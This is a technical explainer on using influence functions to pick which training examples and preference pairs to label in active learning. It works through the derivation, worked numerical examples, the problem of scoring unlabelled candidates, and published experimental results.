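# Influence functions for choosing which training examples and preference pairs to label

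## Choosing which examples to label

In active learning, an algorithm selects which examples people will label, so that a model can reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. An influence function, a tool from statistics, estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted for slightly more, without training the model again. Active learning can use influence functions to estimate how much each unlabelled example would help if someone labelled it, then spend the labelling budget on the examples expected to help most. The idea extends to language models, where the unlabelled item is often a pair of responses and the label records which one a person prefers.

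Labelling data often takes much more work than collecting it. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that a minute of speech takes about ten minutes to transcribe word by word and nearly seven hours to annotate phoneme by phoneme. Large language models have not solved the problem. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on natural language processing in the winter of 2024–25. Of the 138 who had at some point run short of labelled data, 94% agreed that the shortage remains a limiting factor, and only 30% thought synthetic data was a viable solution for their own tasks.

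### The labelling loop

Most active learning is pool-based. It starts with a small labelled training set and a much larger pool of unlabelled examples. In each round, a model is trained on the labelled set and used to compute an acquisition score for every example in the pool. The method ranks the examples by this score, and annotators label the top-ranked ones. These are added to the training set before the next round.

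In practice, annotators label a batch in each round, since they would otherwise sit idle while the model retrained after every label. *ALTO* (2026), a corpus of online gender-based violence in Arabic, French and Swahili, grew in this way. The Arabic part began with 50 texts, followed by batches of 130 and 217, and later rounds added 557 more. The selection rule changed as the project went on. The first batch was chosen only for variety, because a model with no labels can't make useful predictions. Among 33 recent projects that Romberg and colleagues examined, 39% ended when the budget ran out and 30% after a check on held-out labelled data.

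Researchers mostly simulate the labeling loop. They take a labeled dataset, hide most of the labels, and reveal a label when the algorithm selects that example. They then plot accuracy against the number of labels and compare this learning curve with the one for examples chosen at random.

### Three grounds for choosing a candidate

**Uncertainty.** The most common rule picks the candidates whose labels the current model predicts least confidently. With two classes, these are the candidates with a predicted probability close to one half. With more classes, the rule can use the entropy of the predicted distribution, the probability of the top class, or the gap between the top two probabilities. Settles tested the rule on 400 artificial points from two overlapping clusters. A classifier trained on 30 random points reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 points chosen by uncertainty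 reached 0.9. On the real task of telling baseball posts from hockey posts, accuracy after 30 labels was 0.73 with random selection and 0.81 with uncertainty.

The weakness is that a candidate can be uncertain and still unimportant. A garbled document unlike anything else in the pool may sit exactly on the boundary between two classes, but its label would help very little in classifying the other documents.

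**Diversity sampling** favours candidates that differ from the labelled examples and from each other. One common method groups the pool into clusters and picks examples from each. This guards against paying to label many near-copies of the same ambiguous example, but it can spend money on regions the model already handles well. Results vary a good deal with the task. *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning* (2026) compared diversity sampling with confidence-based sampling for reading music scores. In one setting, diversity sampling barely differed from random choice and fell behind a confidence-based rule as the budget grew. In another, it started below random choice and soon matched the best confidence-based rule.

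The most direct approach is to choose the candidate whose label would most improve the model. Settles describes a method for this called estimated error reduction. For each candidate and each label it might receive, the method trains a new model with that labelled example included, measures the expected error, and averages over the labels. With 10,000 candidates and ten classes, choosing one example takes 100,000 training runs. A related method, expected gradient length, needs less computation. It looks for the candidate that would change the model most, but a large change may not be an improvement, and outliers can also produce large changes.

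Instead of retraining the model to test each example, influence functions estimate the direction and size of its effect. Practitioners have mostly stayed with simpler rules such as uncertainty sampling, which dominated the 33 projects in the survey by Romberg and colleagues. Respondents called 91% of those projects successful but judged active learning effective in only 67%. Even the 67% may be too high, since the survey team wrote personally to 601 people who had published on active learning.

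### Loss, gradient, Hessian and reference set

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, given its parameters. For classification, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If a spam filter gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22, and if the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss small.

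The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. If one entry is 4, raising that parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.04, and lowering it by 0.01 reduces the loss by about the same amount. Each labelled example has its own gradient, which shows the direction in which that example pulls the parameters, and these pulls balance out at the end of training.

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and describes its curvature. With a single parameter, the loss is like a valley with the trained model at the bottom. If a new example adds 0.01 to the gradient, the lowest point moves by 0.001 in a steep valley with curvature 10, but by 0.1, a hundred times as far, in a shallow valley with curvature 0.1. So a new example has the most effect where the existing data constrain the parameters weakly.

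Judging whether a change is an improvement also requires a reference set, which is a collection of labelled examples kept out of training where possible. The loss on this set is the reference loss. For example, a hospital adapting a classifier to a new scanner might use 200 labelled images from that scanner. The choice of reference set matters because candidates that help on those images may not help at another hospital. Labelling the reference set also costs money, and a method that selects examples aggressively to reduce the loss on a small reference set can overfit to it.

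### Preference pairs

Many tasks for language models have no single correct answer, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and its label records which response is preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a chatbot whether it knows who the South African president is. One response is "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the person preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source.

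The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into probabilities. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that only the difference in rewards matters:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so we can't infer a response's absolute reward from comparisons alone.

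A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it so that preferred responses score higher. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the person made. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model. (This reference model has nothing to do with the reference set.)

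Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. As Liu and colleagues explain, the best policy under that penalized objective satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term with $Z$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses. What remains goes straight into the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

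$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Training thus makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

A language model can generate almost any number of pairs, but people take longer to judge them. Published figures for cost and time vary widely with the difficulty of the task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, puts the cost at 10 to 70 cents per pair. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes, and the work lasted about nine months. For *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese reward-modelling project, professional annotators who could check facts as they worked completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a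 test set for models that handle images and text, used experts paid 250 dollars an hour and collected three judgements per example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 2 to 5 dollars per human comparison, and a tenth of that for an AI judge, but cites no source.

The labels are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that the close calls uncertainty sampling selects may be the ones people label least consistently.

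### From robust statistics to active learning

Influence functions come from the study of how much a statistical estimate depends on individual observations. Adding 100 to the set of numbers 1 to 5 moves the mean from 3 to about 19, but the median only to 3.5. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) defined this sensitivity in general terms, essentially as the first derivative of an estimator with respect to the data distribution. *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982) developed the idea for regression, where one unusual observation can tilt a fitted line.

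Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to neural networks. They wanted to trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it, and showed how to do this without forming the inverse of the Hessian. They also used influence functions to find errors in datasets. Xu and Kazantsev (2019), in *Understanding Goal-Oriented Active Learning via Influence Functions*, applied them to active learning, which they say was the first such use. They wanted to reduce the computation required by estimated error reduction and similar methods. Their experiments used logistic regression, in one case on text features from a pretrained network, so they don't show how well the approach would work for training an entire large network.

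Much of the later literature uses the same mathematics for different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at another. Explaining a trained model means finding which of its labelled training examples led to a given prediction. Pruning means deciding which labelled examples to keep, perhaps because some are redundant or wrong. In both cases the label is known, so the example's gradient can be computed from it. Active learning has to rank examples before anyone has labelled them. For example, if a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, the two labels would move the model's parameters in opposite directions, and someone has to decide whether to pay for the label before knowing which it will be.

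## Estimating the effect of adding one training example

Suppose for now that we know the smudged digit is a 7. We can then compute the candidate's loss and gradient, and ask how the trained model would change if we added this example to the training set. *Influence Selection for Active Learning* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) also derives its score as if the true label were available, and deals with the missing label afterwards.

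### From a small weight to an influence score

Training on $n$ labelled examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta).$$

We now add the candidate $z$ with a weight $\varepsilon$. The best parameters become $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$, which minimize $R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$. At $\varepsilon=0$ this is the original model. At $\varepsilon=1/n$ the candidate counts as much as each of the other examples, so $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ is the model that retraining on all $n+1$ examples would produce. (Dividing by $n$ instead of $n+1$ rescales the loss but doesn't change which parameters minimize it.) Because the weight can vary continuously, we can differentiate $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ with respect to it.

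At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

This holds for every small $\varepsilon$, which means that the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is zero too. The weight enters both directly, as the factor in front of the candidate's gradient, and indirectly, through the parameters. Differentiating gives

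$$\big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)\big]\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the candidate's own second derivative drops out, and the bracket is just the Hessian $H$ of the original training loss. Solving for the derivative,

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

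Multiplying by $H^{-1}$ increases the candidate's effect on the parameters in directions where the training loss curves gently and reduces it where the loss curves sharply. Eaton (2024) points out in *Influence functions and regularity tangents for efficient active learning* that this is a case of the implicit function theorem, and the same argument gives the sensitivity of the minimum to any other setting in the training objective, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters.

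The last step is to go from the parameters to the reference loss. Write $q$ for the gradient of the reference loss at $\hat\theta$. By the chain rule, the reference loss changes at the rate

$$\mathcal I(z)=-q^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence score. A negative score means the reference loss falls as the candidate gains weight, so the candidate helps. Multiplying the score by $1/n$ gives an estimate of the change in reference loss from adding one whole example. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

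Koh and Liang showed what each part of the formula contributes, using a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. An example's gradient in that model is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong label, so a digit that the model classifies correctly and confidently has almost no influence. Without this factor, many such digits appear important. Leaving out $H^{-1}$ makes every training image of a 7 appear to help with a 7 in the test set, and every 1 appear to harm, because pixel values are never negative. When $H^{-1}$ is included, many of the 7s turn out to be harmful. They are quite unlike the test image by the model's measure of similarity, and training on them lowers the probability it gives to that image being a 7.

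### One vector for the whole pool

The costly part of the formula is $H^{-1}$, since $H$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Fortunately, neither $H$ nor $q$ depends on the candidate. Because $H$ is symmetric, we can do that multiplication first:

$$s=H^{-1}q,\qquad \mathcal I(z)=-s^\top\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

The vector $s$ has one entry per parameter and is computed once for the entire pool. Each candidate then needs one gradient for each label under consideration, and a dot product with $s$. Xu and Kazantsev count 100,000 gradients and one inverse-Hessian-vector product in place of the 100,000 training runs in the earlier example of estimated error reduction. For large networks, that product can only be approximated. Liu and colleagues compute $q$ and then $s$, score every candidate, sort the pool, and send the candidates with the most negative scores to the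 annotators. The next round of training changes the parameters, so $s$ must then be recomputed.

A reference set of 200 images still needs only one such vector, because the gradients of the 200 losses average into $q$. Eaton notes the drawback that a candidate scores zero if it lowers the loss on some reference images and raises it equally on others. Detecting those opposing effects would require a separate vector for each reference image.

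### A worked example

A simple example is a model with one parameter, $\theta$, fitted with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-y)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean of the training data. The model has four training points that average 2, and the candidate to add is $y=7$.

The candidate's gradient is $\theta-y=2-7=-5$. Every example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so $H=1$, and the parameter moves at a rate of 5 per unit of added weight. With $\varepsilon=1/4$, the formula predicts a shift of 1.25. The true shift is 1, because the five points add up to 15 and their mean is therefore 3.

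Now let the reference set be a single point at 4. Its gradient is $q=2-4=-2$, so the influence score is $-(-2)(-5)=-10$, and the predicted change in the reference loss is $-10/4=-2.5$. The reference loss was $\tfrac12(2-4)^2=2$ before the addition and is $\tfrac12(3-4)^2=0.5$ after it, so the actual change is $-1.5$. The predicted change is impossible because the loss started at 2 and can't be negative.

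The estimate has two separate errors, and *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) derives both in general form. The first comes from ignoring the candidate's own curvature. The losses of the original four points have a total curvature of 4, and adding the candidate raises it to 5, but the formula divides the candidate's pull by 4. A Newton step corrects this by using the Hessian of the enlarged training set. It is exact for a quadratic loss like this one and gives a shift of $5/5=1$. The second error comes from ignoring the curvature of the reference loss. Even with the correct shift of 1, a straight line with slope $-2$ predicts a change of $-2$, whereas the real slope flattens as $\theta$ approaches 4. Each error accounts for half of the gap between the estimated change of $-2.5$ and the actual change of $-1.5$.

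With 99 points instead of four, still averaging 2, the same candidate has a predicted effect of $-0.101$ on the reference loss and a true effect of $-0.099$. The error has fallen from two thirds of the true change to about 2%. The predicted shift, $5/n$, and the true shift, $5/(n+1)$, both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the difference between them, $5/(n(n+1))$, shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$. The curvature of the reference loss adds an error proportional to the square of the shift, which also shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$.

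### When the error changes the ranking

Active learning only has to rank candidates, so an error that inflates every score by the same factor is harmless. In the mean example, the factor is the same because every candidate has the same curvature. In most models the factor varies between candidates, so the error can change the ranking.

A candidate's leverage, $h$, is the curvature it would add relative to what the training set already has in the same direction. To predict the effect of removing one example, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) divides the usual estimate by $1-h$, which in models such as linear and logistic regression is equivalent to taking a Newton step. For an addition, the same algebra gives division by $1+h$. In the mean example, $h=1/4$ and the usual estimate is $1.25$, so the corrected estimate is $1.25/1.25=1$, which is the true shift.

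Leverage can reverse the ranking of two candidates, as it does in this example of a line through the origin, $y=\theta x$, fitted by squared loss to points whose squared inputs add up to 4. Candidate A has $x=1$ and lies 3 above the current line. Candidate B has $x=4$ and lies 1 above it. If a steeper line would lower the reference loss, B has the better influence score, because its predicted increase in slope is 1, against 0.75 for A. Refitting with the candidate included increases the slope by 0.2 for B and 0.6 for A. B has a leverage of 4, so the formula overstates its effect fivefold.

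Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove the corresponding result for removals in linear regression in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. The formula underestimates the effect of removing high-leverage points, so it can fail to identify the single most influential training example. For additions, it overestimates the effect of high-leverage points. This is a problem for active learning because candidates with unusual features tend to have high leverage, so the formula exaggerates the effect of outliers, as expected gradient length does.

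Whether a sample is large enough therefore depends on the size of the model. In ordinary linear regression, the average leverage of the training examples is exactly $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of examples. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) finds a similar pattern in logistic regression with normally distributed features, when $d$ is well below $\sqrt n$. When one random example is removed, the error of a Newton step is of order $d/n^2$, while the gap between the Newton step and the influence estimate is of order $d^{3/2}/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 parameters, the influence estimate is roughly ten times less accurate than the Newton step. This means the approximation is weakest in the early rounds of active learning, when labels are scarcest. A penalty on large parameters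 helps, because it adds curvature that doesn't depend on any one example.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs a loss that can be differentiated twice. The hinge loss used in support vector machines consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero away from the kink and doesn't indicate how close an example is to it. Koh and Liang therefore replace the hinge loss with a smooth approximation when they compute influence.

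The formula also requires the loss to be strictly convex, or more precisely to curve upwards in every direction at the solution. This guarantees that $H^{-1}$ exists and that retraining has one minimum to return to. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, $H^{-1}$ reverses the sign of the predicted shift in that direction, so the formula moves the parameters in the way that increases the candidate's loss. If the loss is almost flat, a small gradient produces an enormous predicted shift. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. Older proofs that the approximation is accurate required a minimum curvature at all possible parameter values, which even ordinary logistic regression may lack. The proof in the later of the two papers by Rubinstein and Hopkins requires it only near the endpoint of the Newton step.

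The third assumption is that training has reached the minimum. The derivation starts from a gradient of zero, but developers often stop training early, leaving some gradient $g$. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step from such a point moves the parameters by approximately

$$-H^{-1}g-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

The first part comes from unfinished training and is the same for every candidate, while the second is the usual influence function formula. So if the model is close to the minimum, unfinished training affects the ranking of candidates less than it affects a prediction of the loss.

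Finally, the added weight must be small, as the numerical examples above show. Large networks violate most of these conditions, and the only way to measure how much less accurate this makes the estimates is to retrain.

### Batches and near-duplicates

Annotators label in batches, so the method has to score sets of candidates as well. Suppose that a batch $B$ joins the training set, each member with weight $1/n$. The derivation goes through as before, with the sum of the members' gradients in place of one gradient:

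$$\Delta L_{\text{ref}}\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,q^\top H^{-1}\sum_{z\in B}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z\in B}\mathcal I(z).$$

The batch's first-order score is the sum of its members' scores, as Xu and Kazantsev state in their Remark 2. The best batch of ten is therefore the ten candidates with the best individual scores, and there is no need to compare batches. A pool of 500 candidates contains about $2.5\times10^{20}$ different batches of ten. With two classes, each batch has 1,024 possible sets of labels, and an exact search would train a model for every set of labels in every batch. Many active learning methods add up individual scores for convenience, which Xu and Kazantsev regard as a heuristic at best. In their own method the sum follows from the approximation, and they conclude that greedy selection is "actually well-justified".

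The formula scores each example in a batch against the current model, as if none of the others were being added. Near-duplicates with the same label have nearly the same gradient and so nearly the same score. If a pool of emails contains fifty slightly different copies of one advertisement and one copy ranks first, the other forty-nine rank right behind it, so selecting the top fifty would fill the batch with copies of that advertisement.

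The mean example shows how much this can matter. In the table, we add as many as four copies of the candidate $y=7$ to the four original points and keep the reference point at 4.

| Copies added | Predicted total change in reference loss | True total change | Latest copy, predicted after refitting | Latest copy, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.50 | −1.50 | −2.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | −5.00 | −1.94 | −0.80 | −0.44 |
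| 3 | −7.50 | −1.99 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −10.00 | −1.88 | +0.06 | +0.11 |

The first copy produces most of the reduction in reference loss. The third moves the mean slightly past 4, and the fourth increases the reference loss. The batch formula, however, gives the same $-2.5$ for every copy.

Koh and colleagues give the general rule for identical examples in models such as logistic regression. Under a Newton approximation, removing $m$ copies changes a prediction by their summed influence divided by $1-mh$. For additions the divisor is $1+mh$, so each further copy shifts the prediction less. Hu and colleagues extend the analysis to pairs that are similar but not identical, where the interaction depends on how much the two examples constrain the same direction. They also find that removing two influential examples can have less effect than removing one of them, so correct individual scores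 don't guarantee a correct sum. The rescaled scores of Rubinstein and Hopkins have the same limitation because they are still additive, and the proof of their accuracy assumes that different examples pull in nearly unrelated directions, which is false for near-duplicates.

Xu and Kazantsev do have experimental support. They trained their text classifier on 50 sentences, used another 500 as the pool, and compared predicted and actual effects for 491 batches of ten. When they used the true labels, the approximation was only slightly worse for batches than for single sentences. Predicted effects tended to be too large but still correlated strongly with the actual ones, even though each batch was a fifth the size of the training set.

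However, this result gives little evidence about redundancy. The batches came from sliding a window along a randomly drawn pool, so the members of a batch had no particular reason to resemble each other. The top-scoring candidates are more likely to be alike, because similar examples get similar scores. (Neighbouring windows also share nine of their ten sentences, so the 491 batches amount to far fewer independent tests.) The algebra supports greedy selection when the batch is small compared with the training set and its members are dissimilar, but the highest-scoring batch may not meet the second condition, and in a pool with many near-copies it probably won't.

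One remedy is to score the remaining candidates again after each choice. Hu and colleagues find that when the task is to find influential examples to remove, this adaptive greedy selection captures much of the interaction that fixed scores miss. In the table, refitting after each copy cuts the predicted benefit of the second from 2.5 to 0.8 and correctly identifies the fourth as harmful. But full refitting needs each label before the next choice, and batches are meant to avoid that wait. In linear and logistic regression, an example's curvature doesn't depend on its label, so an algorithm could make part of the correction before anyone labels the chosen candidates, by updating $H$ for them and lowering the scores of their near-copies.

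Scoring examples one at a time can still miss those that matter only in combination. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes a line fitted to five points. The point whose removal changes the slope most isn't among the three whose joint removal changes it most, so a greedy search that starts with that point cannot find those three.

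## Scoring an example before its label is known

The influence score of the smudged digit depends on its gradient, which depends on whether an annotator will call it a 7 or a 1. Averaging the scores for each possible label, weighted by the probability the current model gives that label, produces an expected influence that can't be used to rank candidates. It is the same for every candidate in any model trained by maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct labels.

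### Why the average is zero

Suppose a logistic regression gives the digit a probability $p$ of being a 7 and $1-p$ of being a 1, and let $x$ be the vector of its pixel values. If the label is 7, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)x$. If the label is 1, the gradient is $px$. The influence score is minus the dot product of the gradient with $s=H^{-1}q$, the vector that serves the whole pool. Writing $a=s^\top x$, the two possible scores are

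$$\mathcal I_{7}=(1-p)\,a,\qquad \mathcal I_{1}=-p\,a,$$

and their average is

$$p(1-p)\,a-(1-p)\,p\,a=0.$$

For example, with $p=0.8$ and $a=5$, the score is $+1$ (slightly harmful) if the label is 7 and $-4$ (very helpful) if it is 1. The expected score is $0.8(1) + 0.2(-4) = 0$.

The same thing happens with any number of labels:

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\nabla\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]=-\sum_y\nabla p(y\mid x)=-\nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x)=0.$$

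The derivative of $\log p$ is $\nabla p$ divided by $p$, so the weights cancel in the first step. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

Xu and Kazantsev state this as their Remark 1 and note that it holds for any goal. The gradient of the reference loss and the inverse Hessian only multiply the candidate's average gradient, so a better reference set or a more accurate Hessian can't fix the score. If each example's loss includes a penalty on large parameters, the average is no longer zero, but it is still the same for every candidate. Eaton reaches the same conclusion and proves it for least-squares regression, where the model's labels are spread symmetrically around its prediction. The argument doesn't require convexity, so it applies to deep networks, and it also applies to preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry model, where each label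 has two possible values.

Labels drawn from a model's own probabilities don't, on average, push the model in any particular direction, for the same reason that a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 80% can't expect the next weather report to lower that figure on average. If the forecaster expected that, the forecast should already be lower.

Estimated error reduction retrains the model for every candidate and possible label, but this doesn't help much when the labels are weighted by the model's own probabilities. The average change is zero only to first order, and the true average usually differs slightly from zero because the losses curve. In the earlier example of four points with a mean of 2 and a reference point at 4, suppose the new label is equally likely to be 1 or 3. A label of 3 changes the reference loss by $-0.38$, and a label of 1 changes it by $+0.42$, so the average change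 is only $0.02$. When Xu and Kazantsev retrained a text classifier for each candidate and label, the averages fell within such a narrow range that numerical noise in training could change the ranking.

### Assuming a different label distribution

Many of the remedies replace $p$ with some other probability $r$ that the digit is a 7. The expected influence is then

$$r(1-p)\,a-(1-r)\,p\,a=(r-p)\,a.$$

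Xu and Kazantsev derive the multiclass version, in which the average gradient is proportional to the difference between the model's probabilities and the assumed ones. So a score of this kind can rank candidates only by assuming that the model's probabilities are wrong, and its quality depends on how closely the assumed error matches the actual one.

The simplest choice is to use a **pseudo-label**, which treats the model's most likely label as the true one and so sets $r$ to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues do this in Influence Selection for Active Learning (ISAL). The method needs one gradient per candidate and works even when it is impossible to list every possible label. In object detection, for example, ISAL keeps the predicted boxes that pass a confidence threshold and computes the loss as if they were correct.

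However, a pseudo-label can never reveal a mistake by the model. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, the pseudo-label's gradient is close to zero, and so is the image's score, even though training on its true label could change the model a great deal. The score is also unstable where the model is unsure. With $a=5$, a digit with $p=0.51$ scores $+2.45$ and one with $p=0.49$ scores $-2.45$, so a change of two percentage points in $p$ can move a candidate from one end of the ranking to the other.

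Liu and colleagues compared the pseudo-label with averages over more classes, which incidentally tests the zero-average result. For the averages, they weighted the gradients of the most likely classes by the model's probabilities. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Labels used for scoring | 3,000 images labelled | 5,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
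|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class only | 67.72 | 81.24 | 85.96 | 89.26 |
| Top two classes | 65.65 | 81.20 | 85.37 | 88.15 |
| Top five classes | 65.19 | 78.52 | 85.43 | 89.13 |
| All ten classes | 62.26 | 72.28 | 80.14 | 83.03 |
| None (random choice) | 67.55 | 77.77 | 83.09 | 86.50 |

As expected, averaging over all ten classes gave the worst-performing influence score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gradients for the top two classes sometimes point in opposite directions and partly cancel. By the theorem, the gradients cancel completely for every image when averaged over all ten classes.

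However, neither explanation accounts for a result below random choice. If the remaining differences between scores were only rounding errors unrelated to the images, accuracy should have been about 86.5% at 9,000 labels, but it was 83.03%. The ten-class score did worse than random choice at all four points in the table, so something systematic probably biased it towards less useful images, though the experiment doesn't show what.

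The result for five classes is odd too. The ten weighted gradients add up to zero, so the score from the five most likely classes equals the score from the five least likely with the sign reversed. Yet it nearly matched the pseudo-label at 9,000 labels. I would not read much into differences of a point or so here.

The comparison with random choice is also biased in ISAL's favour, because Liu and colleagues used the test set as the reference set. The effect seems small, since ISAL still reached 88.92% with the initial labelled images as the reference set.

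**Softened and uniform distributions.** Xu and Kazantsev suggest raising each of the model's probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1. A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a very high one makes all labels equally likely, and one close to zero gives the pseudo-label. They propose starting with a high temperature while the model is poor and lowering it as the model improves, but leave this to future work.

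The two-class formula shows a problem with that plan. A temperature above 1 moves $r$ from $p$ towards one half, and a temperature below 1 moves it away from one half, so the sign of $r-p$ flips at $T=1$ for every candidate. As the temperature falls past 1, the scores shrink to zero and then change sign, which swaps helpful and harmful even though the candidates haven't changed. A uniform distribution avoids the switch, but using one amounts to assuming that the model is overconfident everywhere. It gives a score of zero to a candidate with $p=0.5$ and large scores to confident predictions, which is roughly the opposite of uncertainty sampling.

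**The best or worst case over labels.** One can also compute the score for every label and keep the lowest, $\min_y\mathcal I(x,y)$, as the best case or the highest, $\max_y\mathcal I(x,y)$, as the worst case. Since the weighted average is zero, the best case is never harmful and the worst case is never helpful. The best case ignores how unlikely the label may be. With $p=0.99$ and $a=5$, it is $-4.95$, which comes entirely from a label with a probability of 1%. The worst case favours candidates that would have little effect whatever their label.

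The digit with $p=0.8$ and $a=5$ shows how far these rules disagree:

| Rule | Assumed probability of a 7 | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.80 | 0 | no information |
| Pseudo-label | 1 | +1 | harmful |
| Softened, $T=2$ | 0.67 | −0.67 | helpful |
| Uniform | 0.50 | −1.5 | helpful |
| Best case | 0 | −4 | very helpful |
| Worst case | 1 | +1 | harmful |

Xu and Kazantsev tested several of these rules on an artificial dataset whose starting labels they had chosen to mislead the model. A uniform average over the two possible labels picked nearly the same points as scoring with the true labels. The worst-case rule first picked points from two clusters far from the correct boundary, which were of little use. Uncertainty sampling needed 230 labels to reach an accuracy of 96.6%, and 170 of them were for points in the two misleading clusters. This test favours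 the uniform average, though, because that rule ignores the model's confidence and the model had been set up to be confidently wrong. On two real datasets, one of sentences and one of images of letters, with a held-out labelled set as the reference set, none of the rules for filling in the label consistently beat random choice and uncertainty sampling.

There is some more encouraging evidence for the best-case rule. Xiao and Liu (2024), in *Salutary Labeling with Zero Human Annotation*, trained logistic regressions on nine datasets, starting from 300 labelled examples and adding ten in each of ten rounds. When the candidates chosen by the best-case rule received their true labels, average accuracy was higher than with ISAL's pseudo-label scores on seven datasets, uncertainty sampling by entropy on seven, and random choice on six. Pseudo-label scores beat random choice on only four. On the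 Bank dataset, however, the best-case rule reached 66.45%, against 67.77% for random choice and 73.84% for entropy.

Xiao and Liu mainly propose training on the best-case label itself, without an annotator, and this gave higher accuracy than the true labels on all nine datasets. But the best-case label is by definition the one that best suits the reference set. Training on it therefore passes information from the reference labels, which also had to be paid for, into the model.

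### Scoring the size of the effect

A different approach is to stop the positive and negative scores from cancelling by squaring them before taking the average. For two classes this squared influence is

$$p\,(1-p)^2a^2+(1-p)\,p^2a^2=p(1-p)\,a^2.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is least certain, and $a^2$ measures how much the candidate could affect the reference loss. So selecting by squared influence is a form of uncertainty sampling that gives little weight to candidates irrelevant to the reference set. A garbled document would rank low if its features had no bearing on the reference examples.

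Eaton shows that in least-squares regression with the same noise everywhere, the ranking depends only on $(s^\top x)^2$, not on the candidate's label. Computing this takes one dot product per candidate.

Squaring the influence discards its direction. The digit scores $0.8\times1^2+0.2\times4^2=4$, and so does one with $a=-5$, for which the likely label would help and the unlikely one would harm. Eaton concedes that the heuristic is hard to justify in principle, since the aim is to reduce the loss, not just to change it. Its best defense is that it finds the candidates with the most potential to disrupt the model's predictions.

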